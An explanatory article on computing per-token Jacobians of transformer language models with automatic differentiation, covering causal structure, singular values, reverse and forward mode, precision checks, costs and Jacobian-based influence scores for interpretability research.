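# Measuring per-token Jacobians of a transformer by automatic differentiation

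## What is the Jacobian of a transformer at one token?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It turns a text into a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), revises them layer by layer, and uses the last vector to predict the next token. A per-token Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that describes how far and in what direction a later vector moves in response to a small change in the vector at one token of a particular text. Researchers use these matrices in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

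### The parts of a transformer

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out much of the vocabulary that interpretability researchers now use. A transformer first uses a lookup table, the token embedding, to give each token a vector of d numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, also called blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Its width d is 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta.

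Attention moves information between positions. For each receiving token, it computes weights by comparing a "query" made from that token's vector with a "key" made from each token's vector. It then adds up transformed copies of the tokens' vectors (the "values") in proportion to these weights. In a language model, a causal mask gives every later token a weight of zero. The feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms each position's vector separately. Normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before attention or the MLP uses it, does too. After the last layer and a final normalisation, the unembedding matrix W_U converts each position's vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

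Tokens interact only in attention, as the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) points out, so masking the attention is enough to make the whole model causal. The mask has to act on the attention scores before the softmax turns them into weights. Zeroing the unwanted weights afterwards would leave the later tokens in the softmax's denominator, so changing a later token would still change the vectors of earlier ones.

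### Derivatives of one vector with respect to another

The Jacobian of a function that takes a vector and returns a vector is the matrix of its first derivatives. Row i, column j holds the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. For example, the Jacobian of f(x, y) = (x³, 2x² + 5y) at the point (1, 1) has the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). If x increases by 0.01, the Jacobian predicts that the outputs rise by 0.03 and 0.04, and the true changes are 0.0303 and 0.0402. If x increases by 1, it predicts changes of 3 and 4, but the true changes are 7 and 6. A Jacobian describes a function near the point where it is measured and can be badly wrong elsewhere. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) stress this limitation for language models too in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*.

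The Jacobian also describes changes in the output, not the output itself. In the example, multiplying the Jacobian by the input (1, 1) gives (3, 9), but the function's value there is (1, 7).

In a transformer, write h(ℓ,t) for the residual stream after layer ℓ at position t, and L for the last layer. The per-token Jacobian is

J(t′←t) = ∂h(L,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t).

Here t is the source position, where the researcher perturbs the vector, and t′ is the target position, where the researcher observes the effect. The vectors at all other positions stay fixed at layer ℓ, but everything after layer ℓ can change in response. The result is a d × d matrix, which for Llama 3.1 8B has about 16.8 million entries for each choice of text, layer, source and target. A different text gives a different matrix, even if the source token is the same.

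Papers differ in which input and output they use for the derivative. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) differentiates the last position's final vector, after the final normalisation, with respect to the token embedding. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens, differentiates the final layer's residual stream with respect to the residual stream at any layer. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), the output is the logits, so the matrix has one row per vocabulary token and d columns. The chain rule converts one kind of Jacobian into another. For example, the Jacobian to the logits is W_U times the derivative of the final normalisation times J(t′←t).

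There is a larger discrepancy in work on single layers. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, differentiate only what a block adds to the stream and leave out the skip connection, the path that carries the old vector past the block unchanged. For a source and target at the same position, their matrix is therefore the full one-layer Jacobian minus the identity matrix. Subtracting the identity can change a matrix's properties a great deal, so a reader who compares numbers across papers has to check whether each paper includes the skip connection.

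### All pairs of positions in a short text

For a four-token text and a fixed layer ℓ, the sixteen source-target pairs form a 4 × 4 grid. Each cell below stands for a d × d matrix.

| Target ↓ / Source → | 1 "The" | 2 "cat" | 3 "sat" | 4 "down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 "The" | J(1←1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 "cat" | J(2←1) | J(2←2) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 "sat" | J(3←1) | J(3←2) | J(3←3) | 0 |
| 4 "down" | J(4←1) | J(4←2) | J(4←3) | J(4←4) |

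Each column shows which positions a small change to one token can affect, and each row shows which tokens can affect one target. The cells on the diagonal are the same-position Jacobians. The six cells above the diagonal are zero because the target comes before the source, and the causal mask prevents a token from affecting earlier positions. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) proves this for a causal attention map and calls the pattern "block lower-triangular". In a text of n tokens, n(n+1)/2 of the n² cells can be non-zero.

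The zeros depend on both positions belonging to the same causal sequence. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), which applies Jacobian methods to models that process both images and text, keeps the rule inside the language model but drops it for derivatives that start in the image encoder, because image patches and text tokens form separate sequences and neither comes before the other.

### The chain rule over layers

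The layers between ℓ and L run in sequence, so the chain rule gives the whole derivative in terms of the derivatives of single blocks. Let G_m(r←u) be the derivative of position r's vector after block m with respect to position u's vector before it. When r and u are the same position, this matrix is the identity plus the derivative of what the block adds. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) uses this form for each layer. When r is later than u, there is no identity term, because the skip connection stays within each position and only attention passes information from u to r.

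With two tokens and two remaining blocks, the effect of token 1 on token 2 is

J(2←1) = G₂(2←2) G₁(2←1) + G₂(2←1) G₁(1←1).

The perturbation can cross over in the first block and then stay at token 2, or stay at token 1 and cross in the second block. (The matrix for the later block stands on the left, since it acts last.) For token 1's effect on itself the chain rule likewise offers two terms:

J(1←1) = G₂(1←1) G₁(1←1) + G₂(1←2) G₁(2←1).

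But G₂(1←2) is zero because the mask prevents token 2 from affecting token 1, so only one product remains.

The argument holds for any depth and any length of text. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, write the general Jacobian as a sum over directed causal paths, with one product of block derivatives for each path. Along such a path the position can stay the same or increase. A path that leaves position t has reached a later position and can never come back, so the only path from t to t stays at t in every block. The same-position Jacobian is therefore exactly the ordered product

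J(t←t) = G_L(t←t) ⋯ G_{ℓ+1}(t←t),

with no approximation, provided that each factor comes from the real forward pass on the full text.

This shortcut does not work for cross-position Jacobians. With N blocks remaining and a target k positions after the source, the number of routes is the binomial coefficient "N + k − 1 choose k". For 32 blocks, there are 32 routes to the next token, 528 to the one after it, and about 1.1 billion to a token ten positions on. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) noticed the same asymmetry in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, where the last input token has a single path to the final prediction and the number of paths grows very quickly for earlier tokens. Their bound on the derivative assumes that attention weights do not depend on the input and that constants can replace normalisation, but the route count needs neither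 assumption. The count does not determine how large a Jacobian is, because the products along individual routes may be tiny or may cancel.

The same-position Jacobian still depends on the rest of the text, even though there is only a single route across positions. Changing the vector at t changes its query, which changes the attention weights on every earlier token. The derivative includes this effect, although the earlier tokens' vectors stay fixed. Fernando and Guitchounts multiply one-layer Jacobians as described above, but they run each block on the last token's vector alone. With only one token, the attention weight is always 1, so the effect disappears and their product differs from J(t←t) on the full text.

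A signal can also take many paths through the blocks. If R₁ and R₂ are the derivatives of what two blocks add at position t, the same-position product is (I + R₂)(I + R₁) = I + R₁ + R₂ + R₂R₁, where I is the identity. The four terms correspond to skipping both blocks, passing through only the first, passing through only the second, and passing through both. Elhage and colleagues used this kind of expansion to analyze small transformers without feed-forward layers. For N blocks the expansion has 2ᴺ terms, but multiplying the N factors in order gives their sum without listing them.

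### Singular values and effective rank

The matrix has 16.8 million entries, too many to read directly, so researchers summarise it by how much it stretches different directions. Any matrix turns a sphere of small perturbations into an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one. If the sphere has radius 1, the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes are the singular values.

The earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24. It stretches a nudge along (1, 1) by a factor of 6.71 and turns it to point along (1, 3). It stretches a nudge along (1, −1) by a factor of 2.24 and turns it to point along (3, −1). Every other nudge is a combination of these two, so its stretch factor lies between these values. A singular value of zero would mean that the matrix maps nudges along some input direction to zero. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* calls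 such a direction "causally inert".

Ostrow and colleagues interpret singular values as the growth of a perturbation over depth. They divide the logarithm of a singular value by the number of layers crossed to get an average growth rate per layer. A singular value of 8 over three layers means that the perturbation doubles at each layer on average. Multiplying the singular values of individual blocks' Jacobians does not generally give the singular values of their product, because the direction that one block stretches most may be one that the next block shrinks.

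The ordinary rank of a matrix counts its non-zero singular values. That is 2 in the example, and it would still be 2 if the smaller value were a billionth of the larger. Effective rank also takes the sizes of the singular values into account. Fernando and Guitchounts square the singular values and divide each square by the sum of the squares, which gives shares that add up to 1. They then compute the Shannon entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and take its exponential. The example gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an effective rank of 1.38. If the two singular values were equal, the effective rank would be 2.

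Other papers use the name "effective rank" for different formulas. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) leaves the singular values unsquared and applies the measure to stacks of residual-stream vectors, not to Jacobians. With unsquared values, the shares in the example become 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank becomes 1.75. Mudarisov and colleagues use the participation ratio, which is the square of the sum divided by the sum of the squares. They apply it to the eigenvalues of a matrix that weights the Jacobian by its effect on the predicted probabilities. On the example's squared singular values, the participation ratio is 1.22. The same small matrix thus has an effective rank of 1.22, 1.38 or 1.75 depending on the formula, and the gap can be much wider when there are thousands of singular values, many of them small.

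### The effect of an internal vector in one text

Many interpretability methods establish what information an internal vector contains. For example, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to recover some property of the text from the vector. The probe may succeed even if the model never uses that property afterwards. Attention weights show which positions a layer draws on, but Liu and colleagues warn that they do not directly measure a token's causal influence on the output.

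The Jacobian describes how a small change to an intermediate vector affects vectors downstream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the aim as characterising an intermediate vector by its "first-order causal effect" on the model's outputs. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. To first order, the final vector at t′ shifts by J(t′←t) δ, and the unembedding (with the derivative of the final normalisation) converts this shift into a change in every logit. The researcher can thus predict which next words become more likely, then run the altered model to check.

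The Jacobian can also be used to find which input perturbation most affects a chosen output. Liu and colleagues choose a direction v in the output, such as the unembedding vector of one word, and multiply the Jacobian on the left by vᵀ. The length of the resulting row vector is, to first order, the largest change along v that a unit-length perturbation can cause. In the two-by-two example, choosing the second output gives the row (4, 5), whose length is about 6.4, and the most effective perturbation points along (4, 5). Automatic differentiation computes such a row with one backward pass, without building the full matrix.

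All of this is specific to the text at hand. Anthropic's researchers regard that as a drawback for their purpose, because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with its use of the concept in that prompt. They average over a corpus to isolate the general disposition. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer may want to keep the part specific to the prompt.

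## How does automatic differentiation compute the matrix?

A transformer's forward pass is a sequence of simple operations, such as matrix multiplications, additions and exponentials, each with a known derivative. Automatic differentiation software records these operations and their intermediate values while the model runs on a text, then uses the chain rule to combine their derivatives. Libraries such as PyTorch include this software because training a neural network also requires derivatives.

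Automatic differentiation computes the matrix exactly, apart from rounding. The main alternative, finite differences, involves nudging an input, rerunning the model and dividing the change in the output by the size of the nudge. This only approximates the derivative, but it is a useful check because it does not rely on the recorded operations.

Automatic differentiation gives exact derivatives of the code that ran, which may not be the computation the researcher has in mind. Fernando and Guitchounts, for example, compute exact Jacobians with a standard PyTorch function, but they use inputs of one token, so the matrices are not exact for the model processing the full text.

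### Rows from reverse mode, columns from forward mode

A small example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = x₁x₂. The inputs can represent residual streams of width 1 at two token positions, and the outputs can represent later vectors at the same positions. The second input has no effect on the first output, as under a causal mask. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the outputs are 4 and 6, and the Jacobian has the rows (4, 0) and (3, 2).

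Reverse mode works from the outputs back to the inputs. The researcher supplies a seed, which is a weight for each output, and the backward pass returns the derivatives of the weighted sum. The seed (1, 0) selects y₁. The software has recorded that x₁ was 2 and that the operation was a square, so it returns 2 × 2 = 4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The seed (0, 1) selects y₂. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, so the software uses the stored values to return 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂.

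A backward pass seeded with a vector u computes uᵀJ, a vector-Jacobian product (VJP). If u is one-hot, with a 1 at output i and 0 elsewhere, the result is row i of the Jacobian J. A full d × d matrix therefore takes d backward passes, as Liu and colleagues point out, but these passes can all use the record of a single forward pass.

Forward mode works from the inputs to the outputs. Its seed v is a direction in which to perturb the input, and the pass returns the Jacobian-vector product (JVP) Jv. In the example, the seed (1, 0) gives (4, 3), the first column of the matrix, and (0, 1) gives (0, 2), the second column.

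Either mode needs d passes for a d × d matrix. A backward pass from one target position gives derivatives with respect to every source position and every earlier layer, so reverse mode fills a row in the previous section's grid of source-target pairs. A forward-mode pass from one source position and layer gives derivatives for every target position and every later layer, so forward mode fills a column.

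Researchers often need only the Jacobian's product with a vector, so they never build the matrix. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) combines the two modes. A JVP gives the change in the logits when an internal vector moves along v, the derivative of the softmax converts this into a change in probabilities, and a VJP maps the result back to the internal vector's space. Building the Jacobian here would be wasteful because it has one row for each vocabulary token.

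Two rounds of reverse mode can also produce a JVP. A backward pass with seed u outputs g(u) = Jᵀu, which is linear in u, so differentiating vᵀg(u) with respect to u gives Jv. In the example, g(u) = (4u₁ + 3u₂, 2u₂). With v = (1, 0), vᵀg(u) is 4u₁ + 3u₂, whose derivatives are 4 and 3, the first column of J again. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) uses this "double-backward" construction to multiply Jacobians by vectors that represent people, countries and other entities.

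### Every layer and source position from one target

The procedure below computes the per-token Jacobians for one target position t′. It runs B copies of the text side by side and gives each copy a different seed, so one backward pass returns B rows. The copies do not interact. For simplicity, we assume that B divides d.

```
run the model on B copies of the text, recording the operations
keep h[ℓ] for every layer ℓ                  # shape [B, T, d]

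for start in 0, B, 2B, ..., d − B:
    seed = zeros of shape [B, T, d]
    for b in 0 .. B − 1:
        seed[b, t′, start + b] = 1           # one output coordinate per copy

    G = backward pass from h[L] with this seed,
        collecting the gradient at every h[ℓ]

    for each layer ℓ, source position t ≤ t′ and copy b:
        J[ℓ, t][start + b, :] = G[ℓ][b, t, :]
```

The backward pass has to go through every layer between the target and the earliest layer of interest, so the gradients at the layers on the way cost almost nothing extra. Each gradient holds the other positions' vectors at the same layer fixed, as the definition of J(t′←t) requires. The software must keep the record of the forward pass until the last seed is done. (PyTorch deletes it after one backward pass unless told otherwise.)

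Ostrow and colleagues used reverse mode to compute full matrices for four open models, each from a source token at the middle block to the next token at the last block. Eight source positions in each of 96 texts gave 768 matrices per model. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a set of averaged Jacobians for a model of width 6,144, was computed in batches of 64 seeds, so each text needed 96 backward passes.

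When the target comes after the source, the tokens between them are held fixed to the actual text, as they are in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. In a real conversation, a perturbation might cause the model to choose a different next word, which would change everything after it. The Jacobian leaves this effect out because the choice of a token is discrete and has no useful derivative.

### Several targets at once give a sum

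Seeding both outputs at once in the small example would save a pass, but it would return only sums of derivatives. The seed (1, 1) returns (7, 2), where 7 is the sum of ∂y₁/∂x₁ = 4 and ∂y₂/∂x₁ = 3. The two derivatives can't be recovered from this sum, because derivatives of 6 and 1 would also give 7.

Similarly, in a transformer, setting the seed to one-hot vector i at every position returns, for each source t, row i of the sum of J(t′←t) over all targets t′ from t onwards. The pseudocode in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* computes this sum intentionally, because the paper's Jacobian lens doesn't require a separate matrix for each target. The lens multiplies an intermediate vector by a Jacobian averaged over many texts and decodes the result into words. The paper's companion code, *jacobian-lens*, also sums over targets and then averages over sources.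 Removing the average over sources does not give per-token Jacobians, because each matrix is still a sum over all the targets of its source.

*JLence*, an independent reimplementation, also merges the sources. It adds the same perturbation vector to every position and differentiates with respect to that vector. In the small example, this would return a single number, 7 + 2 = 9.

The two programs also scale their results differently. At the target layer, each same-position Jacobian is the identity and each cross-position Jacobian is zero, so for a text of S tokens, the sum over all pairs is S times the identity. *JLence* divides by the number of pairs, S(S+1)/2, which gives 2/(S+1) times the identity, as its tests confirm. Anthropic's procedure divides by the number of sources, which gives the identity. For 128 tokens, with no positions left out, the results differ by a factor of 64.5. This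 difference does not affect the words the lens shows, because a normalisation step follows the multiplication, but it would change any comparison of singular values.

### All same-position Jacobians in one sweep

Computing J(t←t) for all T tokens one target at a time would take T·d seeds. Seeding all positions at once takes only d, but the sum at each source position then includes cross-position terms. Blocking those terms in the backward pass leaves only the same-position term in each sum.

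In the small example, the two positions mix because x₁ appears in y₂ = x₁x₂. If the software treats that x₁ as the constant 2 when it differentiates, the outputs are still 4 and 6, but the seed (1, 1) now returns the two same-position derivatives, (4, 2).

In a transformer, one position affects another only through the keys and values in attention. When token t reads from another token s, the code should treat s's key and value as constants. When token t reads from itself, its key and value stay differentiable, and so does its query in both cases. For each attention head, with stop(·) marking a quantity that the backward pass treats as constant:

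```
score[t, s] = q[t] · stop(k[s])              # for s < t
score[t, t] = q[t] · k[t]
a[t, :]     = softmax(score[t, :] / √d_head) # over s ≤ t
out[t]      = Σ over s < t of a[t, s] stop(v[s])  +  a[t, t] v[t]
```

The forward pass computes the same values as before. One backward pass, seeded with the i-th one-hot vector at every position, returns row i of J(t←t) for every token and layer. Repeating this for all d one-hot vectors gives the full matrices.

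This gives J(t←t) exactly. In the notation of the previous section, G_m(t←t) is the derivative of block m's output at t with respect to its input at t, with the inputs at other positions fixed. The keys and values of other tokens depend only on those other inputs, so they are already constants in this derivative, and blocking gradients through them leaves G_m(t←t) unchanged. J(t←t) is the product of the G_m(t←t) alone, so it is unchanged too. Blocking also sets every G_m between different positions to zero, which makes all cross-position Jacobians zero.

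The query must stay differentiable, because its effect on the attention weights is part of the same-position Jacobian. Blocking everything from other positions would lose this part. Setting the attention weights between positions to zero in the forward pass would be worse, because it would change what the model computes. Anthropic's researchers tried a "self-only" lens that keeps only the effect on the present token "with cross-position attention zeroed". Whether this lens averages the true same-position Jacobians depends on exactly what the code zeroes.

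Feed-forward and normalisation layers need no blocking, since they treat each position separately. *Chaos in reason* (2026) uses this to compute their Jacobians for many tokens together, in chunks, and avoids a Jacobian of the full sequence because of the memory it needs. Some models also mix positions outside attention, for example with convolutions or recurrent layers, and the researcher would have to block those paths too. A simple test is to compare one token's matrix with the one from the single-target procedure.

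### Which vector the code captures

*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports four incorrect attempts to reproduce Anthropic's method. All four produced plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a published lens revealed the errors.

The first mistake was capturing the vector that enters block ℓ. In Anthropic's code, "layer ℓ" means the vector that leaves the block, so this off-by-one error gave the Jacobian of the neighbouring layer. Its cosine similarity with the published Jacobian was 0.96, high enough that the difference could be mistaken for noise.

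Anthropic's paper defines the lens with the final layer's residual stream as the target, and its pseudocode uses that as the default. But its appendix explains that the Claude Sonnet 4.5 lens used throughout the paper stops one block earlier, because the last block sometimes added noise to the readouts. The Olmo lenses also use the output of the next-to-last block.

The other two mistakes affect only averages. The last token of a text has itself as its only target, so including it adds a matrix close to the identity to the average. Pooling all positions from all texts gives long texts more weight than averaging within each text first would.

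The target vector can legitimately be taken before or after the model's final normalisation, but the two choices give different Jacobians. In version 5 of Hugging Face's transformers library, the last hidden state that a model returns has already been through this normalisation, while the earlier ones have not. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) uses this normalised vector as its target. Code that captures the last block's output directly gets the vector before normalisation. In a model with root-mean-square normalisation, making the last vector slightly longer does not change its normalised version (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The Jacobian from the last layer to the normalised vector therefore has a singular value of about zero in that direction, whereas the Jacobian to the unnormalised vector is the identity.

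Researchers can catch this mistake by normalising the captured vector, if it has not already been normalised, and then decoding it with the unembedding. The result should equal the model's own logits. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* repeats this check in every run, and *JLence* found a maximum difference of 0.0 on four models.

### Attention kernels and numerical precision

Attention has several software implementations that compute the same function. The plain one, often called "eager", performs each step separately, while fused kernels combine the steps into one faster routine that uses less memory. Ordinary backward passes work with both, but fused kernels often do not support the second derivatives that the double-backward construction requires. Ostrow and colleagues and *JLence* use eager attention. The one-sweep method requires eager attention because the code has to treat a token's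 own key and value differently from those of other tokens.

Precision matters more for computing a Jacobian than for running a model. Many models run in bfloat16, a format with two to three significant decimal digits, while float32 has about seven. If rounding perturbs the matrix by 0.4% of its largest singular value, any singular value smaller than that could be mostly rounding error, which would distort measures such as the effective rank. Ostrow and colleagues use float32, as does *JLence*. The Inkling lens uses bfloat16 for most of its arithmetic and float32 for adding up results. Its developers computed it in two halves and checked the merged average to within 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, which tests the merging but not the derivatives. Averaging over many tokens can also cancel some of the rounding error, which is not possible with a single token's Jacobian.

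*When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) measures Jacobians of networks that solve Sudoku puzzles by applying the same layers repeatedly. These networks normally run in bfloat16, but the study computes the Jacobians in float32. It also turns off a GPU setting that lowers the precision of matrix multiplication, and uses a single attention implementation so that PyTorch does not vary it with the hardware. With these settings, the differentiable code reproduced a float32 forward pass with a maximum difference of 0. This confirms that the code computes the right function, although the Jacobians describe the float32 network rather than the bfloat16 one.

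On Macs, *JLence* runs the backward passes one after another. It avoids PyTorch's built-in functions for computing many rows at once because they may return zeros without warning on Apple's graphics processors.

### Comparison with finite differences

The usual finite-difference check compares Jv with

[F(h + εv) − F(h − εv)] / 2ε,

where F is the rest of the network and ε is the step size. If ε is large, the curvature of F causes an error. If ε is small, the two outputs are nearly equal and their difference disappears in rounding. Take y₁ = x₁² at x₁ = 2 on a computer that keeps four significant digits. A one-sided step of 0.01 gives (4.040 − 4.000)/0.01 = 4.0, the right answer. With a step of 0.0001, the computer rounds both outputs to 4.000 and returns a derivative of 0.

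*JLence* reports this loss of signal in float32 on Google's Gemma-2-9b. The discrepancy between the automatic derivative and the finite-difference estimate was 0.5% at a step of 0.1, 7% at 0.01 and 33% at 0.001. An error in the automatic derivative would not make the discrepancy grow steadily as the step shrinks. At suitable step sizes, the discrepancies on the tested models ranged from 0.5% to 2.1%. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post about two small models from OpenAI, describes the same problem. Its check in float64, which has about sixteen digits, gave a maximum relative error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁷. A disagreement of a few per cent in float32 is therefore weak evidence of a bug until the researcher has tried other step sizes or higher precision.

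### Exact checks and their blind spots

Several checks have an exact right answer and need no step size:

| Check | Correct result | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian from the target layer to itself | Identity | 1.00000 on two models (*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*) |
| Target before source | Zero | Zero (*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*) |
| VJP against the full matrix | Equal | Difference of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ (*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*) |
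| All layers in one batch against one layer alone | Equal | Equal (*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*) |

Another exact check is to compare forward and reverse mode, because uᵀ(Jv) should equal (uᵀJ)v. In the small example with u = (1, 1) and v = (1, 0), forward mode gives Jv = (4, 3), so uᵀ(Jv) = 4 + 3 = 7. Reverse mode gives uᵀJ = (7, 2), so (uᵀJ)v is the first entry, which is also 7.

None of these checks would necessarily expose an off-by-one layer error, since the Jacobian of the wrong layer is still a valid Jacobian. Another popular check tests only the decoding step, because it replaces the computed Jacobian J with the identity. It confirms that the Jacobian lens then matches the logit lens, an older method that decodes an intermediate vector directly. *JLence* and the GPT-2 post both ran this check and found a difference of exactly zero.

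Comparing the matrices with someone else's can catch errors of convention, provided the measure of similarity is strict enough. The final code behind the Olmo lenses reproduced a published lens for another model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a cosine similarity of 0.9984 across twelve concept words. *jspace-lenses* reports similarities between 0.66 and 0.98, depending on the layer, for its own code and a published lens for the small model Pythia-70m. The off-by-one error alone scored 0.96, so values in this range cannot rule out a mistake, but the two lenses may also differ because they come from different texts. Two lenses for the same Olmo model, made from separate sets of 25 texts, had a similarity of 0.987.

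The identity matrix from the skip connection also inflates these scores, because it makes unrelated Jacobians look alike. In the Olmo tests, a model with random weights scored 0.509 against the fully trained one. A backward pass with seed v returns v plus the blocks' contribution, so the developer subtracted v before comparing. The random model's score then fell to 0.008.

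## What does it cost, and what can be measured more cheaply?

A researcher can compute full per-token Jacobians for a few tokens, but doing so for every pair of tokens in a large collection of texts is impractical. The resources required depend on the number of passes through the model, the arithmetic in each pass and the space needed to store the results. The estimates below are calculated for a model about the size of Llama 3.1 8B, with width d = 4,096, 32 layers and 8 billion parameters, on a text of 128 tokens.

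### Passes, arithmetic and storage

Computing one matrix takes d passes in either mode, but the same backward passes also give the matrices for every other source and layer, while the forward-mode passes give those for every other target. Which mode takes less compute therefore depends on which matrices the researcher wants.

| Matrices wanted | Backward passes | Forward-mode passes | Number of matrices | Storage in float32 |
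|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source, layer and target | 4,096 | 4,096 | 1 | 67 MB |
| Last token as target, all sources and layers | 4,096 | 16.8 million | 4,096 | 275 GB |
| First token as source, one layer, all targets | 524,288 | 4,096 | 128 | 8.6 GB |
| Same-position only, all tokens and layers | 4,096 | 131,072 | 4,096 | 275 GB |
| All pairs, all layers | 524,288 | 16.8 million | 264,192 | 17.7 TB |

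(The same-position figures assume that the code blocks derivatives through other tokens' keys and values.)

Running the model takes about two operations per parameter and token, a multiplication and an addition, or 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 128 ≈ 2 × 10¹² operations in total. A backward pass takes about as many if it leaves out the gradients of the weights, which only training needs. One target position requires 4,096 backward passes, or about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, which take about 14 minutes on hardware that sustains 10¹³ float32 operations per second. All 128 targets would take about 30 hours, or half that if the text is cut off after each target, which the causal mask allows.

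For a fixed number of layers, the parameter count grows roughly with the square of the width. Doubling the width therefore multiplies storage by four and arithmetic by eight, because it requires twice as many passes and each pass takes four times as much computation.

Storage can be the tighter limit even for a single target. Each backward pass computes one row of each of the 4,096 matrices, but singular values require a complete matrix. The researcher can store all the matrices in 275 GB, or store one layer's matrices at a time in 8.6 GB and repeat the 4,096 passes for each layer. The second option takes about 16 times as much arithmetic, because each pass can stop at the chosen layer and so crosses about half the model on average. Storing the results in bfloat16 halves the space but adds rounding error that float32 avoids.

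Using fewer seeds reduces the number of backward passes and the storage needed. For example, the seeds can be the unembedding vectors of 50 chosen words, passed back through the final normalisation. Fifty backward passes then give the effect of each source token at each layer on those words' logits, and the results take up 3.4 GB instead of 275 GB.

### What a corpus fit computes and discards

The usual procedure for a corpus-averaged Jacobian also makes d backward passes per text. Because it seeds all target positions at once, these passes produce a full matrix, summed over target positions, for every source token and layer. The program then averages these matrices over tokens and texts and keeps one per layer. For 32 layers, this takes 2.1 GB regardless of the number of texts.

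Keeping the individual matrices would therefore require no extra passes, but it would take 275 GB of storage per text. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* used 25 documents of up to 128 tokens for its fit and left out the first four positions and the last one. Its averaged matrices for 16 layers of the final model take up about 1.1 GB. The per-token matrices averaged to produce them would take up 3.3 TB if every document had the full 128 tokens.

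A target-summed matrix may be enough to describe a token's overall effect in its context. Separating the targets would require d passes per target.

### One backward pass for one direction

The Jacobian Scopes of Liu and colleagues use one VJP to score how much each input token influences a chosen property of the output. Token t's score is the length ‖vᵀJ_t‖, where J_t is the Jacobian from that token's embedding to the last position's normalised vector y. The three versions of the method differ in the choice of v.

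Semantic Scope uses the unembedding vector of a chosen word, so the score measures how strongly a token can affect that word's logit. In a demonstration on Llama 3.2 1B, "Columbia" had the most influence on the prediction "liberal", and "the South" had the most on "conservative". In another prompt, "deceive" had the most influence on the logit of "truthful". Because the score is a length, it cannot show whether a token raises or lowers the logit.

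Temperature Scope sets v to the unit vector along y. The logits are W_U y, so lengthening y without changing its direction scales up all the logits and makes the prediction more confident. Liu and colleagues show that if the pattern of the logits stays fixed, ranking tokens by their effect on this length also ranks them by their effect on the prediction's entropy. Changing a token can also alter the pattern, which the score does not account for. The score also works only because the final normalisation in these models multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight after bringing the vector to a standard size. If the weights were all equal, the length of y would never change and every score would be zero.

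Fisher Scope considers the whole predicted distribution. The usual measure of how far a distribution p has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Its first derivative at the starting point is therefore zero, and the leading term is quadratic. For a small change δ to token t's embedding,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ J_tᵀ F J_t δ, with F = W_Uᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W_U.

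F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the prediction is to changes in y. We can compute it directly from the logits and the unembedding. Fisher Scope sets v to u₁, the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue. With a vocabulary of two words, F has only one direction with a non-zero eigenvalue, which is the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. Fisher Scope would measure which input tokens can shift the model's choice between those words.

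Finding u₁ takes little extra computation. An iterative method needs only products of F with a vector. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, each product takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations, a thousandth of a backward pass.

The full quadratic form has more than one direction, however. The expected KL divergence from a small random perturbation is proportional to Σ λᵢ‖uᵢᵀJ_t‖², where λᵢ and uᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of F. On 1,000 passages, λ₁ was about 37% of the sum of the eigenvalues, and the first ten eigenvalues together were about 65%. For a particular token, each direction's share of the expected KL divergence also depends on ‖uᵢᵀJ_t‖².

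### How well the influence scores predict ablations

Liu and colleagues tested the scores by setting the highest-scoring 5%, 10% or 20% of input embeddings to zero and measuring how much the log-probability of the correct next word fell. A larger fall suggests that the method picked tokens the model relies on. They tested six models with one to four billion parameters on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a story passage) and IWSLT2017 (German-to-English translation).

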